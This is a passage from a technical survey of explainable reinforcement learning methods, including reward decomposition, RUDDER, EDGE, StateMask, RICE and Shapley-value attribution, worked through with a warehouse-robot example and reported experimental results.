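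The second option leaves the agent unchanged and trains separate predictors to describe it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) train predictors to estimate the total reward a fixed policy will collect over one step, two steps, three steps and so on. Subtracting each total from the next gives the expected reward at each step. Repeating this for each reward type splits the return by both type and time. The method can also estimate the probability of an event, such as running out of fuel, at each step. The predictors can learn from data collected by a more exploratory policy, so they also cover actions the agent would not normally take.

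Their example is a simulated taxi that earns 10 points for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping them off, and loses 100 if it runs out of fuel. Traffic holds it up on one move in ten. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed a pick-up after four or five steps and a drop-off after about ten. With 9 units, it showed the taxi refuelling first and picking up the passenger at about step 18 or later. A person watching the taxi would have had trouble guessing that one unit of fuel made this difference.

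Ruggeri and colleagues checked the forecasts against exact calculations. The average squared error in the probabilities was below 0.001 for every event, but the largest errors reached 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.78 for actions it did not. Questions such as "why not turn east?" depend on a forecast for an action the agent rejected, so an individual comparison can be badly wrong even though the method is reliable on average.

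An analyst who has a simulator can split the expected return without training another model. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a language model rewrite the reward function's code to return each component separately. The system then runs the trained policy in the simulator and records how much of each component arrives at each step. The paper demonstrates this on a controller for four connected water tanks. A second language model checks the rewritten code, which is sensible because a mistake there would mislabel the results. The paper's headline accuracy of 96.7% measures how often the system picked the right explanation tool for a user's question, not how accurate the split was.

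The last two options also work for PPO agents. But a PPO agent does not act on values, so the parts explain the outcome of its choices rather than the choices themselves.

### What people learned from reward bars

Two research teams have tested whether reward bars help people understand an agent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people without training in AI to watch an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of several objects, and participants predicted its choice before seeing it. Depending on their group, they also saw reward bars for six reward types, saliency maps marking the parts of the input that most affected the agent's values, both, or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

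People who saw both the bars and the saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither kind of explanation alone produced a significant improvement. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars wrote better descriptions than those who had not (p = 0.012), but the evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086). Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars.

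The bars also helped some participants find a fault. Eight people, all of whom had seen bars, noticed that the agent expected heavy penalties for damaging its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. The trained agent seemed to attack its allies only when it had no other option. But Anderson and colleagues had trained it with Sarsa, so its values still included penalties for friendly fire caused by random moves during training.

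The bars improved people's general understanding of the agent, but there is no good evidence here that they made its next move easier to predict. Prediction accuracy varied greatly between decision points, and no group improved over the session. At one point, everyone who had seen only the bars guessed wrong, apparently because they overlooked how much the agent's own health affected its choice. At three others, the people with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. The group with both also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

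Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combined reward bars with a policy summary, a small selection of situations meant to show how an agent generally behaves. Some participants saw situations where the choice of action made a large difference to the Q-value, while others saw situations drawn at random from the agent's play. Half of each group also saw reward bars. After screening, the study had 127 participants for a motorway driving game and 159 for Pacman. For each pair of reward types, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, participants judged which the agent valued more.

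Bars significantly improved the answers in both games. Summaries alone helped only in Pacman, and adding them to the bars brought no significant overall gain, though it may have helped when the agent's priorities were close. For a driving agent rewarded 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, average success was 55% with bars and selected situations, 44% with bars and random situations, and 18% to 26% without bars, but the confidence intervals for the first two figures overlap widely. Participants with bars performed better than those with selected summaries but were no more confident or satisfied.

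These results probably overstate how useful the bars are. Septon and colleagues suggest that the task may have suited reward decomposition too well, since a chart of expected rewards nearly gives the answer. For Pacman, they also worked out the correct priorities partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars display. They trained each head on its own best next action, the rule that produces 6 and 8 at the fork. This rule can inflate the bars, but that would not necessarily have lowered participants' scores, because they had to name priorities rather than forecast rewards.

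### Names, retraining and shared causes

Someone has to decide which reward types the bars show, and this decision can change the explanation even when the agent stays the same. In the corridor example, one advantage of 4 for deliveries outweighed disadvantages of 2 and 1. Suppose the designer had recorded deliveries to two customers separately, with an advantage of 2 for each. Neither advantage alone outweighs the total disadvantage of 3, so the positive part of the MSX now needs both. The negative part also grows from one disadvantage to two, because it must outweigh the advantage of 2 that remains when one customer is removed. The explanation grows from two items to four, although the robot's values and choice do not change.

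Some reward functions are not already divided into parts. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) describes a way to learn a decomposition in which an agent pursuing one part does not collect another. This makes the parts distinct, but a person still has to work out what each one represents. The problem is harder when the reward comes from a reward model, a neural network that scores a language model's answers during training. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes specific features that distinguish high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones, rather than using a fixed list of qualities such as correctness or clarity. It then adds each feature to one answer and removes it from another, and keeps the feature only if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score. This can reveal features nobody thought to name, but it explains the scores and does not provide a Q-value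 for each feature.

Building decomposition into an agent's training can also change how well the agent learns. MacGlashan and colleagues added it to soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous control, and their first version performed clearly worse than the original across eight tasks. Soft actor-critic keeps two value networks and uses the lower estimate as a safeguard. One cause of the worse performance was taking the lower estimate separately for each reward type, which mixed the two networks and made the total too low. The researchers fixed this by using all the parts from the network with the lower total. They also adjusted the training updates to reduce conflicts between heads. The final version slightly outperformed the original on average, with more variation between runs.

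An engineer may want to use an agent's separate heads as controls. *Strategy Masking* (2025) multiplies each head's output by an adjustable weight before adding them up, so turning down one weight changes the agent's choices, even after training. The heads' forecasts then become less reliable, because each head learned to predict what the agent would collect if it kept acting as it did in training, and the new weights change how it acts.

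Finally, separate bars can make one cause look like several. If a worker steps into the corridor, the robot's expected delivery reward falls because it will have to wait, and its expected penalty for closeness to people grows. An RDX would show two reasons to take the ramp, although both come from the same worker. The bars still add up correctly, but an analyst could easily mistake them for independent evidence. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that reward decomposition does not show which parts of the state affect each bar. Its method learns a mask for each reward type that selects the relevant features, and one feature can affect several types. The masks are learned together with the policy, so the method cannot simply be applied to a finished agent.

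Links between reward types can also matter during training. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) studies vision-language models trained on several rewards with GRPO, and gives an upper limit on how much worse a model can do if training treats the rewards separately instead of together. Part of that limit grows with the covariance between the rewards, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Showing the covariance beside a reward chart would be a useful warning, since two rewards with a high covariance may well have a common cause.

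## Finding the time steps that decided the return

An analyst investigating a failed delivery needs to find the critical steps, where a different action would have changed the episode's return substantially. These steps can come well before the reward, so a forecast of when rewards will arrive does not identify them. The warehouse robot receives its 10 points at the handover but may have secured or lost them at a junction a minute earlier.

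Some methods train a model to predict the return and credit each step with the change in the prediction at that step. Others estimate a step's importance from the agent's value function. A third group replaces the agent's actions in a simulator and measures the effect. Replacing actions gives the most direct evidence, though it can miss steps that mattered.

### Credit from changes in a predicted return

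*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2019) presents a training algorithm for tasks where the reward comes long after the actions that earned it. It trains an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence and keeps a memory of it, on completed episodes. After each step, the network predicts the episode's full return from everything so far. The step's credit is the change in this prediction, and the first step's credit is the first prediction itself.

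Suppose the robot earns 10 points for a punctual delivery and nothing for a late one, without discounting. One failed episode might look like this:

| Event | Predicted return | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The robot leaves the dock | 6 | +6 |
| It enters the corridor | 8 | +2 |
| A worker blocks the corridor and the robot waits | 3 | −5 |
| It turns back towards the ramp | 1 | −2 |
| It arrives late | 0 | −1 |

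The credits add up to the last prediction, because the earlier predictions cancel. If the last prediction is wrong, the algorithm adds the error as a separate reward at the end, so the total always equals the actual return.

The largest loss here came when the worker appeared, and it would be unfair to blame all of it on the robot's decision to wait. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that when the whole reward comes at the end, the ideal credit for a step is Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). Adding and subtracting V(sₜ) splits this into two parts:

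[Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] + [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)]

The left-hand bracket is the advantage of the agent's action. The right-hand bracket measures luck, meaning how much better or worse the new state is than the agent could have expected. If V was 3.5 after the worker blocked the corridor, the robot lost 4.5 points because of the worker and 0.5 because it waited.

A finished policy that always takes the same action in a given state has an advantage of zero at every step, so all its credit after the first step comes from luck. If the robot takes the same wrong turn in every episode, a well-trained predictor includes the loss in its prediction from the start, so the prediction does not fall at the turn. This matters less during training, because the agent still tries other actions. To explain a finished policy, an analyst would need to add episodes in which the robot turns the other way.

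The predictor can also put credit in the wrong place. If a late state contains a record of everything the agent has achieved, the network can predict the return from that record and ignore the actions responsible. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem, and reduce it by giving the network the differences between consecutive states. Prediction errors can also misplace credit. If the estimate moves from 6.0 to 6.4 and then to 5.9 over two steps that changed nothing, those steps receive credits of +0.4 and −0.5. An LSTM is less prone to this than a network that evaluates each state separately, because its consecutive predictions share a memory and tend to have similar errors.

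In the Atari game Bowling, the reward arrived about 200 frames after the first relevant action. RUDDER moved this reward to the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. Its average score was 192, compared with 56 for a PPO agent without reward redistribution. RUDDER's advantage was much smaller across 52 Atari games, where it scored higher in 29 and the PPO agent scored higher in 23.

Better training is only indirect evidence that the credits are right. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also prove that any redistribution that preserves each episode's total leaves the optimal policies unchanged. An extreme case is uniform redistribution, which *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists among the successors to RUDDER. It gives every step the same share, so each step of a 50-step delivery worth 10 earns 0.2. These credits add up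 to the correct total but don't show which step mattered.

### Importance weights learned from many episodes

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, built a return predictor specifically to explain trained agents. It needs only recorded states, actions and rewards. One network summarises each step and another summarises the whole episode. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, then turns these summaries into one number per step, fₜ. It measures similarity both between individual steps and between whole episodes. Finally, a linear regression predicts the return y:

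y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise

EDGE ranks the steps by their weights, w. In the basic version, these weights are the same for every episode, so w₃₀ always applies to step 30. This works best when episodes unfold at a similar pace. If a worker delays the robot by five steps, it reaches the junction at step 35 instead of step 30. EDGE can partly correct for this by also selecting steps that correlate strongly with the top-ranked ones, or by using a small network to set new weights for each episode. A step with a large weight can still contribute little to the prediction, because its contribution is wₜfₜ, which is close to zero if fₜ is.

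Guo and colleagues tested the rankings by attacking the agents. They took 2,000 episodes that an agent had won, found the 30 steps most often ranked important, and forced random actions at those steps in 500 new games. In Pong, a table-tennis video game, this cut the win rate by 65 percentage points with EDGE's steps and 20 with RUDDER's. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a simulated humanoid tries to run past a blocker, the drops were 35 and 33 points, too close to show which method was better.

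They also used the rankings to repair an agent. In one version of You-Shall-Not-Pass, the blocker had learned to throw itself to the ground, and seeing this made the runner fall over. Hiding the blocker from the runner at the steps EDGE selected raised the runner's win rate by 35 percentage points, while using RUDDER's steps raised it by 9. A successful repair is better evidence for the rankings than a successful attack, because arbitrary disruptions often make an agent lose but rarely make it win.

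### Moving reward back along a chain of causes

RUDDER and EDGE learn from an agent's own episodes which events are associated with a high return. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) uses a language model's general knowledge instead. Its explanatory world model gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a log of the episode. For each outcome, the language model lists earlier events that plausibly contributed to it and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. These links form a graph running backwards from the outcomes.

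An ordinary program then moves the reward from the outcome back along the graph to the outcome's causes. It drops any cause whose weight is below a threshold and divides the reward among the rest in proportion to their weights. If a cause has causes of its own, the program passes that cause's share back to them in the same way, up to a maximum number of links.

Suppose the language model attributes the robot's 10-point delivery to choosing the corridor, with a weight of 0.9, and collecting the parcel, with a weight of 0.6. The corridor choice gets 10 × 0.9/1.5 = 6 points and the collection gets 4. If the graph also traces the corridor choice to an earlier stop at the charger, a limit of two links moves all 6 points to that stop. The total is still 10, but the analyst has to choose the limit, and that choice can change which step looks decisive.

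Corcoll and colleagues show the same effect in Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools. Three episodes each ended with a reward of 4.00, made up of 0.5 for wood, 1.5 for a wooden sword and 2.0 for stone. The first link traced the reward to those three achievements. Only the second link credited placing a table and making a pickaxe, which the agent needed to do to get that far. Collecting wood ended up with the most credit, about 1.6 to 1.8 points.

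The graph does not depend on how much each outcome is worth. If the warehouse doubles the delivery reward, the program can recalculate the credits as 12 and 8 without calling the language model again.

The evidence for the method comes from training agents on the redistributed rewards. In Crafter, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, these agents earned about twice the return of agents trained with LaRe, another method that uses a language model to assign credit. In WordCraft, a game of combining items to make new ones, Corcoll and colleagues knew the true recipes, so they could build a perfect graph for comparison. On the harder version, agents trained with the language model's graphs scored almost as well as those trained with the perfect ones. This suggests that most of the important links were right, but the test compared scores rather than the links themselves, and agents can train well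 even when a fair number of links are wrong.

For an analyst, the main danger is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The program accepts only events that occurred in the episode, but an explanation can still draw false connections between them. For example, because flat batteries often delay robots, a language model might attribute a delay to the battery when the cause was a worker in the way.

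### Why a high value does not mark a decisive step

An analyst who has the agent's value function could rank the steps by V(s) instead of training a predictor. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares its own method with three others, including this one, which it calls Value-max. On the robot's three-step trip down the corridor, with a discount factor of 0.9, V rises from 8.1 to 9 to 10 only because the reward is getting closer. Value-max would rank the handover first, although the robot made its only real choice at the dock.

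A better measure is the lazy gap, the difference between the best action's Q-value and the average over actions. It is large where a careless choice would greatly reduce the expected return and zero where all actions are equally good. But Q-values average over everything that might follow an action, and the return of one episode depends on only one of those possible outcomes.

Suppose turning left at a junction leads to a 10-point delivery 90% of the time and turning right does so 40% of the time. The Q-values are 9 and 4, and the lazy gap is 9 − 6.5 = 2.5. In one episode, the robot turns left, and a power cut then stops every robot in the building. The robot would have earned nothing on either route, so the turn had no effect on this return. At another junction, each route is blocked half the time, so both Q-values are 5 and the gap is zero. If only the left route is blocked in a particular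 episode, the choice determines whether the robot earns the 10 points.

To find a step's effect on a particular episode, the analyst has to rerun that episode with a different action at that step and the same power cuts and blockages. A lazy gap shows more generally where the agent should be careful.

The estimates may also be too smooth. Cheng and colleagues note that value functions tend to give similar values to consecutive states, which fits the flat predictions that Li and colleagues found in PPO critics. Many agents have no Q-values, so an analyst must estimate them with extra simulations.

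### Randomising the steps that do not matter

Cheng and colleagues' method, StateMask, looks for the steps at which the agent could act at random without lowering its return. It trains a second network, the mask network, which reads the current state and outputs 0 to keep the agent's action or 1 to replace it with a different action chosen at random. The agent's policy stays fixed throughout. The analyst needs a simulator and the ability to query the policy, but not its weights or value function.

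Training reduces the gap between the expected return of the masked agent and that of the original:

|η(masked) − η(original)|

Here η is the expected return from the start of an episode. A mask that never randomised anything would make the gap zero and explain nothing, so the training objective can also include a bonus for each randomised step. After training, a step's importance is the probability that the mask network keeps the agent's action. In Pong, StateMask gives low importance to steps where the ball is travelling towards the opponent and the paddle can move almost anywhere. It gives the highest importance to steps where the ball is approaching the agent's paddle.

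The absolute value makes training unstable because an update that raises a low return can overshoot, and the next one can push it too far back. StateMask limits how much each update can change the masked return. If the original return is 10 and the masked return is 8, the new masked return must lie between 8 and 12, so the gap cannot grow beyond 2. Cheng and colleagues prove that the gap never grows under these limits, but their implementation approximates the limits with PPO's clipping rule.

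StateMask was tested on ten tasks: Pong, You-Shall-Not-Pass, a penalty shoot-out called Kick-And-Defend, CartPole, Pendulum, StarCraft II, Connect 4, noughts and crosses, the board game Breakthrough and the card game DouDizhu. Over 500 episodes of each, randomising the masked steps changed the average return by 5.2% on average across the tasks. The change ranged from zero in CartPole to 15% in DouDizhu, so some of the masked steps in DouDizhu did matter.

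The masking bonus had a weight of zero in five of the ten tasks, including StarCraft II and both humanoid games. In those five, the objective did not reward the network for randomising more steps, so the number it randomised must have depended on its starting weights and the course of training. Changing the bonus made little difference to test scores in Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass, but in the five tasks without the bonus, a high importance is still weaker evidence that the agent needed its own action.

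### How well the rankings predict damage

To compare methods, Cheng and colleagues adapted a fidelity score from EDGE. They take the steps that a method ranks in the top 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and find the longest unbroken run among them. They replay the episode up to the start of that run, substitute random actions until its end, and then let the agent finish normally. The score is

fidelity = log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / L)

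where d is the change in return, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the run and L is the length of the episode. A high score means that disrupting a short stretch changed the return a lot.

Suppose a method selects 10 steps of a 200-step episode, and random actions at those steps change the return by 8 out of a maximum possible change of 10. The method's score is log(0.8/0.05), or about 2.8 with natural logarithms. If another method selects 40 steps and random actions there change the return by the full 10, its score is log(1/0.2), or about 1.6. If the random actions don't change the return, the score is not finite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

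StateMask had the highest score in all ten tasks at all four percentages. However, the test favors StateMask because its mask network learns from the effects of random actions, which the score also measures. The score also leaves out top-ranked steps outside the longest consecutive run. If a method correctly picks 20 steps but the longest run is two, the test disrupts only those two.

Cheng and colleagues also repeated the attack test from EDGE, forcing random actions at the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest. The table shows the change in the agent's win rate, in percentage points:

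| Game | EDGE | Value-max | Lazy gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| Kick-And-Defend | −10.5 | −24.6 | −28.3 | −28.4 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3 | −26.3 | −22.6 | −35.4 |
| Breakthrough | −6.5 | −18.0 | −18.9 | −88.7 |
| StarCraft II | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 | −83.0 |

StateMask was far ahead in Pong and Breakthrough. It tied with the lazy gap in Kick-And-Defend, and its leads in Connect 4 and StarCraft II were within the variation between runs. When the attack covered 30% of steps, the differences shrank further, and in You-Shall-Not-Pass three of the four methods cut the win rate by the same 62 points.

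EDGE's result in You-Shall-Not-Pass is odd, because the fall here was less than 3 points, while Guo and colleagues had reported 35 in the same game. The two teams chose the steps to attack differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a gap this wide is a reason to distrust any ranking of methods based on one version of the test.

In a separate survey of 41 people, 71% chose StateMask's highlights as the best match to their intuition when the agent was strong, and 59% did when it was weaker. This supports the claim that the explanations are plausible, but adds little to the evidence that they are faithful.

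### When the mask hides the agent's mistakes

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, simplified the training. They assume that in every state, a random action is on average no better than the agent's own. Masking can then never raise the expected return, so the absolute value is unnecessary. The mask network can simply maximise the masked agent's return, with a bonus for each randomised step:

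R′ = R + αm

Here R is the ordinary reward, m is 1 if the program randomises the action and 0 otherwise, and α sets the size of the bonus. Ordinary PPO can train this network. Across four simulated robots and four applications, including driving and network defence, training took 16.8% less time on average than with StateMask, with comparable fidelity scores.

The assumption fails when the agent reliably makes a bad choice. Suppose the robot always turns into a blocked aisle and earns nothing, while the only other turn leads to a delivery worth 10. Under RICE's objective, randomising this step earns 10 points plus the bonus, so the mask network learns to randomise it and gives the robot's mistake the lowest possible importance. Under StateMask's objective, randomising the step would create a gap of 10, so the network learns to keep the robot's action and marks the step as critical.

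Cheng and colleagues had seen this problem in the StateMask experiments when they tried maximising the return with partially trained agents. In Breakthrough, the masked agent's return differed from the unmasked agent's by 29%, compared with 13% for standard StateMask, and fidelity was poor. RICE's comparable scores suggest that the problem does not always arise. But RICE is meant for agents whose training has stalled, and these are quite likely to make the same mistakes consistently, so StateMask's original objective is the better choice for an analyst looking for mistakes.

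RICE uses the critical steps as starting points for further training, as Yu, Guo and colleagues do in *AIRS* (2023) for security applications. Unlike the StateMask tests, RICE's experiments include a comparison with randomly chosen steps. In the driving task, the agent's score rose from 10.3 to 17.0 when training restarted from RICE's steps and to 11.7 when it restarted from random ones. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the score rose from 3,559 to 3,664 with RICE's steps and to 3,649 with random ones, so random steps produced about 86% of the gain. Improvement after restarting from selected steps is therefore evidence for the selection method only to the extent that it exceeds the improvement from random steps.

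### What a random action is compared with

A step's measured importance depends on which alternative actions the agent's choice is compared with. Suppose a robot at a junction takes the best turn, which leads to a return of 10. The other turn leads to 9, and driving into the wall leads to 0. A random alternative returns 4.5 on average, so the robot's choice seems to add 5.5, but it adds only 1 compared with the other turn. Giving the robot another action that returns 0, such as reversing into a shelf, lowers the average to 3. The same choice then seems to add 7, although the policy's behaviour at the junction and the value of each turn are unchanged.

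Importance scores from different tasks are not comparable because the number of actions varies widely. CartPole has two actions, so StateMask's "random" alternative is always a push in the opposite direction, while the StarCraft II agent has 165. For an audit, it may be more useful to substitute the action that a competent operator would have considered.

Random actions can also take the agent to states it never saw in training. Ten random moves may leave the warehouse robot in a storage bay it has never entered, where its policy's output is essentially arbitrary. The return then falls partly because the robot cannot find its way out. That part of the drop reflects a weakness in the policy and does not show that the ten original actions were especially good.

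Randomising a step can also cause the opposite error, making an important step look unimportant. Suppose the robot has never learned to use a short cut that begins with three left turns. Randomising one step might produce the first left turn, but the policy then takes over and steers the robot back to its usual route. The return barely changes, so the step looks unimportant, even though the short cut would have saved the delivery. RICE, by Cheng and colleagues, describes a related limit called a cold start. When the policy has visited very few of the states that a good policy would reach, its critical steps are of no use for retraining.

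### Small shifts and one learned cause

Changing every action slightly keeps the agent closer to familiar states. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add a small, normally distributed random shift to each action and record the total reward. From many episodes, they learn a causal model with only two variables, a cause Z and the total reward Y, in which Y is a linear function of Z plus noise.

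Two learned functions connect this small model to the full episode. One condenses all the states and actions into Z, and the other condenses all the shifts into a single change to Z. Training adjusts them until the small model responds to shifts in nearly the same way as the simulator. To keep Z readable, Kekić and colleagues build it as a sum of separate terms:

Z = Σⱼ Σₜ wⱼ,ₜ φⱼ,ₜ(xⱼ,ₜ)

Here xⱼ,ₜ is the value of feature j at time t, φ is a bell-shaped curve that responds to a range of values, and w is a learned weight. Plotting the weights shows which values, at which times, are associated with high or low returns. The plot describes the policy over many episodes and doesn't identify the turning point of a single one.

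The method revealed a bias in a policy that swings a pendulum upright. Although the task is symmetrical, the policy earned more when the pendulum started on one side and swung clockwise than when it started on the other and swung anticlockwise. Comparing the average rewards from the two starting positions confirmed this. For a second policy, the function for shifts indicated that more negative torque late in the episode would raise the return. Recordings of the episodes showed that this was because the policy often let the pendulum tip over at the top.

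In a table-tennis simulation, the robot arm did well when it swung back before the ball arrived and poorly when it swung forward too early. Returns were also low for balls that bounced close to the net or travelled towards the outside edge of the table, and the positions of 400 missed balls matched this pattern. The robot didn't choose the ball's path, and the researchers shifted only the robot's actions, so the findings about the ball identify difficult situations. The weights on the shifts show what the robot could do differently.

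Kekić and colleagues prove that the learned cause is unique, apart from its scale and starting point, but only for a certain class of systems and only if the small model matches the full one exactly. Real tasks will rarely meet that last condition. Small shifts also suit continuous actions such as torque better than choices between separate routes, because a slightly stronger push towards the corridor will not show what would have happened on the ramp.

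### Two keys and one door

Even a perfect simulator can lead an analyst to the wrong conclusion if two steps could each have done the same job. Suppose an agent picks up two keys, either of which opens a door worth 10 points, and a random action always misses the key. The four possible tests give these returns:

| First key step | Second key step | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's action | Agent's action | 10 |
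| Random | Agent's action | 10 |
| Agent's action | Random | 10 |
| Random | Random | 0 |

When either of two steps is enough to earn the return, randomising only one of them changes nothing. A test of single steps therefore gives both a score of zero, even though the agent would have earned nothing without at least one of them. A score of zero means that the agent could have done without that step, given everything else it did.

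Lazy gaps have the same problem. At the first key, the agent can still collect the second, and at the second key it already holds the first, so the gap is zero both times. RUDDER's result depends on its data. If the agent sometimes misses keys, the predicted return jumps at the first key, which gets all the credit. If the agent always collects both, the model predicts 10 points from the start and neither key changes the prediction.

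StateMask randomises many steps in the same episode, so it can detect that the agent needs at least one of the keys, but it doesn't favour either. One mask keeps the agent's action at the first key and randomises it at the second. An equally good mask randomises the action at the first key and keeps it at the second if the agent still has no key. In the original episode, the agent already holds a key when it reaches the second, so this other mask may mark both steps as unimportant.

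The fidelity score can give a correct explanation the worst possible score. If the mask correctly keeps the step where the agent picks up one key, and the test randomises only that step, the agent picks up the other key and the return stays at 10. The test detects the keys' joint effect only if both pickups fall within the same unbroken run of steps.

The causal model of Kekić and colleagues has a different problem because it adds up a separate term for each time step and has no term for combinations of steps. Its data may also contain very few examples of the combination. If small shifts make the agent miss each key independently in 1% of episodes, it misses both in only 1 episode in 10,000.

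Depending on its instructions, an explanatory world model could cite both keys and give each 5 points. One prompt that Corcoll and colleagues tested tells the language model to check whether removing an event would make the outcome less expected, and to leave out redundant events on the same path. A model that followed this check literally would exclude both keys, because removing either one would leave the other to explain the outcome.

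Other combinations of steps can also distort single-step tests. If the door needed both keys, randomising either step would lose 10 points, so the two effects would add up to 20 for a return of only 10. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask also has a problem when a helpful step and a harmful one offset each other. Randomising both leaves the return unchanged, so StateMask can miss both steps.

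Testing steps in groups would reveal these combinations, but the number of groups grows quickly. A 200-step episode has 19,900 pairs of steps, and if a door has two spare keys, the analyst would have to test triples. The analyst can reduce the number of tests by grouping steps that serve the same purpose, such as every step at which the agent picks up a key.

Shapley values can divide the credit once the group results are known. Whichever key comes first in the order adds 10 points and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each key 5. If the door needed both keys, the second key in the order would add the 10 points, and the average would again be 5 each. The Shapley values are therefore the same whether one key is enough or both are needed, and distinguishing the two cases requires the four returns in the table.

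## Attributing actions and returns to state features with Shapley values

Shapley values can divide credit among the features of a single state, as well as among the steps of an episode. These features might include the robot's position, its battery charge and whether a worker is nearby. An analyst can then estimate how much the battery reading contributed to the robot's choice of the ramp, or to the return that followed. The estimate depends on what the analyst assumes the robot would have done without that reading.

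### Averaging over every order

Lloyd Shapley proposed the calculation in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. A characteristic function, v, gives the amount v(C) that each group of players C could obtain together. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every group C that does not contain i, and n is the number of players. The first bracket is the proportion of all joining orders in which exactly the members of C come before i, and the second is the amount i adds by joining C.

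Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament with 100 seats, where parties A and B hold 49 each and party C holds 2. A vote needs a majority, so any two parties can pass it together and none can pass it alone. If the parties join one at a time, the second to join always supplies the majority. Each party is second in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, although C has only two seats.

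Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between the value with all the players and the value with none.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Nullity: a player that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Linearity: if two games are added together, each player's shares add up too.

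These conditions guarantee a consistent division of whatever v measures. They don't guarantee that v measures what the analyst wants to know.

When the players are state features, efficiency means that the shares add up to the difference between the agent's behaviour and a baseline, usually its average behaviour. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) applied Shapley values to three agents playing the video game Ms. Pacman. One agent chose the same action throughout its recorded games, and its shares were negligible. This is correct, because no feature changed what the agent did, but it doesn't explain why the agent had settled on that action.

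The number of feature groups doubles with each extra feature, so calculating Shapley values exactly is practical only for states with few features. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to approximate them.

### What the agent would do with less information

A trained policy needs a complete state as input, so before calculating Shapley values the analyst must define what the policy would do given only some of the state's features. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek introduced a framework for this, called SVERL, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) and extended it in 2025. SVERL has separate characteristic functions for behaviour, outcomes and predictions.

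For behaviour, v(C) is the probability of an action a when the agent knows only the features in C:

π_C(a | s) = E[π(a | S) | S_C = s_C]

To calculate it, the analyst averages the policy's probability of choosing a over all the states the agent visits in which the features in C have their current values, giving more weight to states the agent visits more often. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other policy using only these features approximates the original with a lower mean squared error in the action's probability.

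Averaging probabilities avoids the mistake of averaging the actions themselves, which the 2025 paper finds in some earlier work. If a program numbers its actions 1 for left, 2 for stop and 3 for right, the average of left and right is 2, or "stop", which the policy might never choose.

To explain outcomes, v(C) is the expected return from state s if the agent uses π_C whenever it is in s and its original policy everywhere else. Hiding features only in s isolates their contribution to the decision in that state. The 2023 paper also defines a global version that hides a feature in every state. This version could help a city decide which kind of road marking matters most for driverless cars.

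For predictions, v(C) is the average value estimate over the states that match the known features. The agent's behaviour never changes in this calculation.

### The two road signs in numbers

The self-driving car described earlier turns right at the first junction, where the sign reads "right, 10 miles", and left at the second, where it reads "left, 2 miles". It visits each junction once per trip, so when it knows neither feature, it is equally likely to be at either. These are all the values needed for the Shapley formula:

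| Junction and target | Both known | Direction only | Distance only | Neither | Share of direction | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: probability of turning right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First: outcome | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First: prediction | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second: probability of turning left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second: outcome | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
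| Second: prediction | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Either feature alone identifies the first junction, so whichever is added first raises the car's probability of turning right there from 0.5 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

The outcome shares at this junction are zero because both routes are equally long. At the second junction, learning either feature raises the expected return from 4 to 9, so the two share the gain of 5 points equally.

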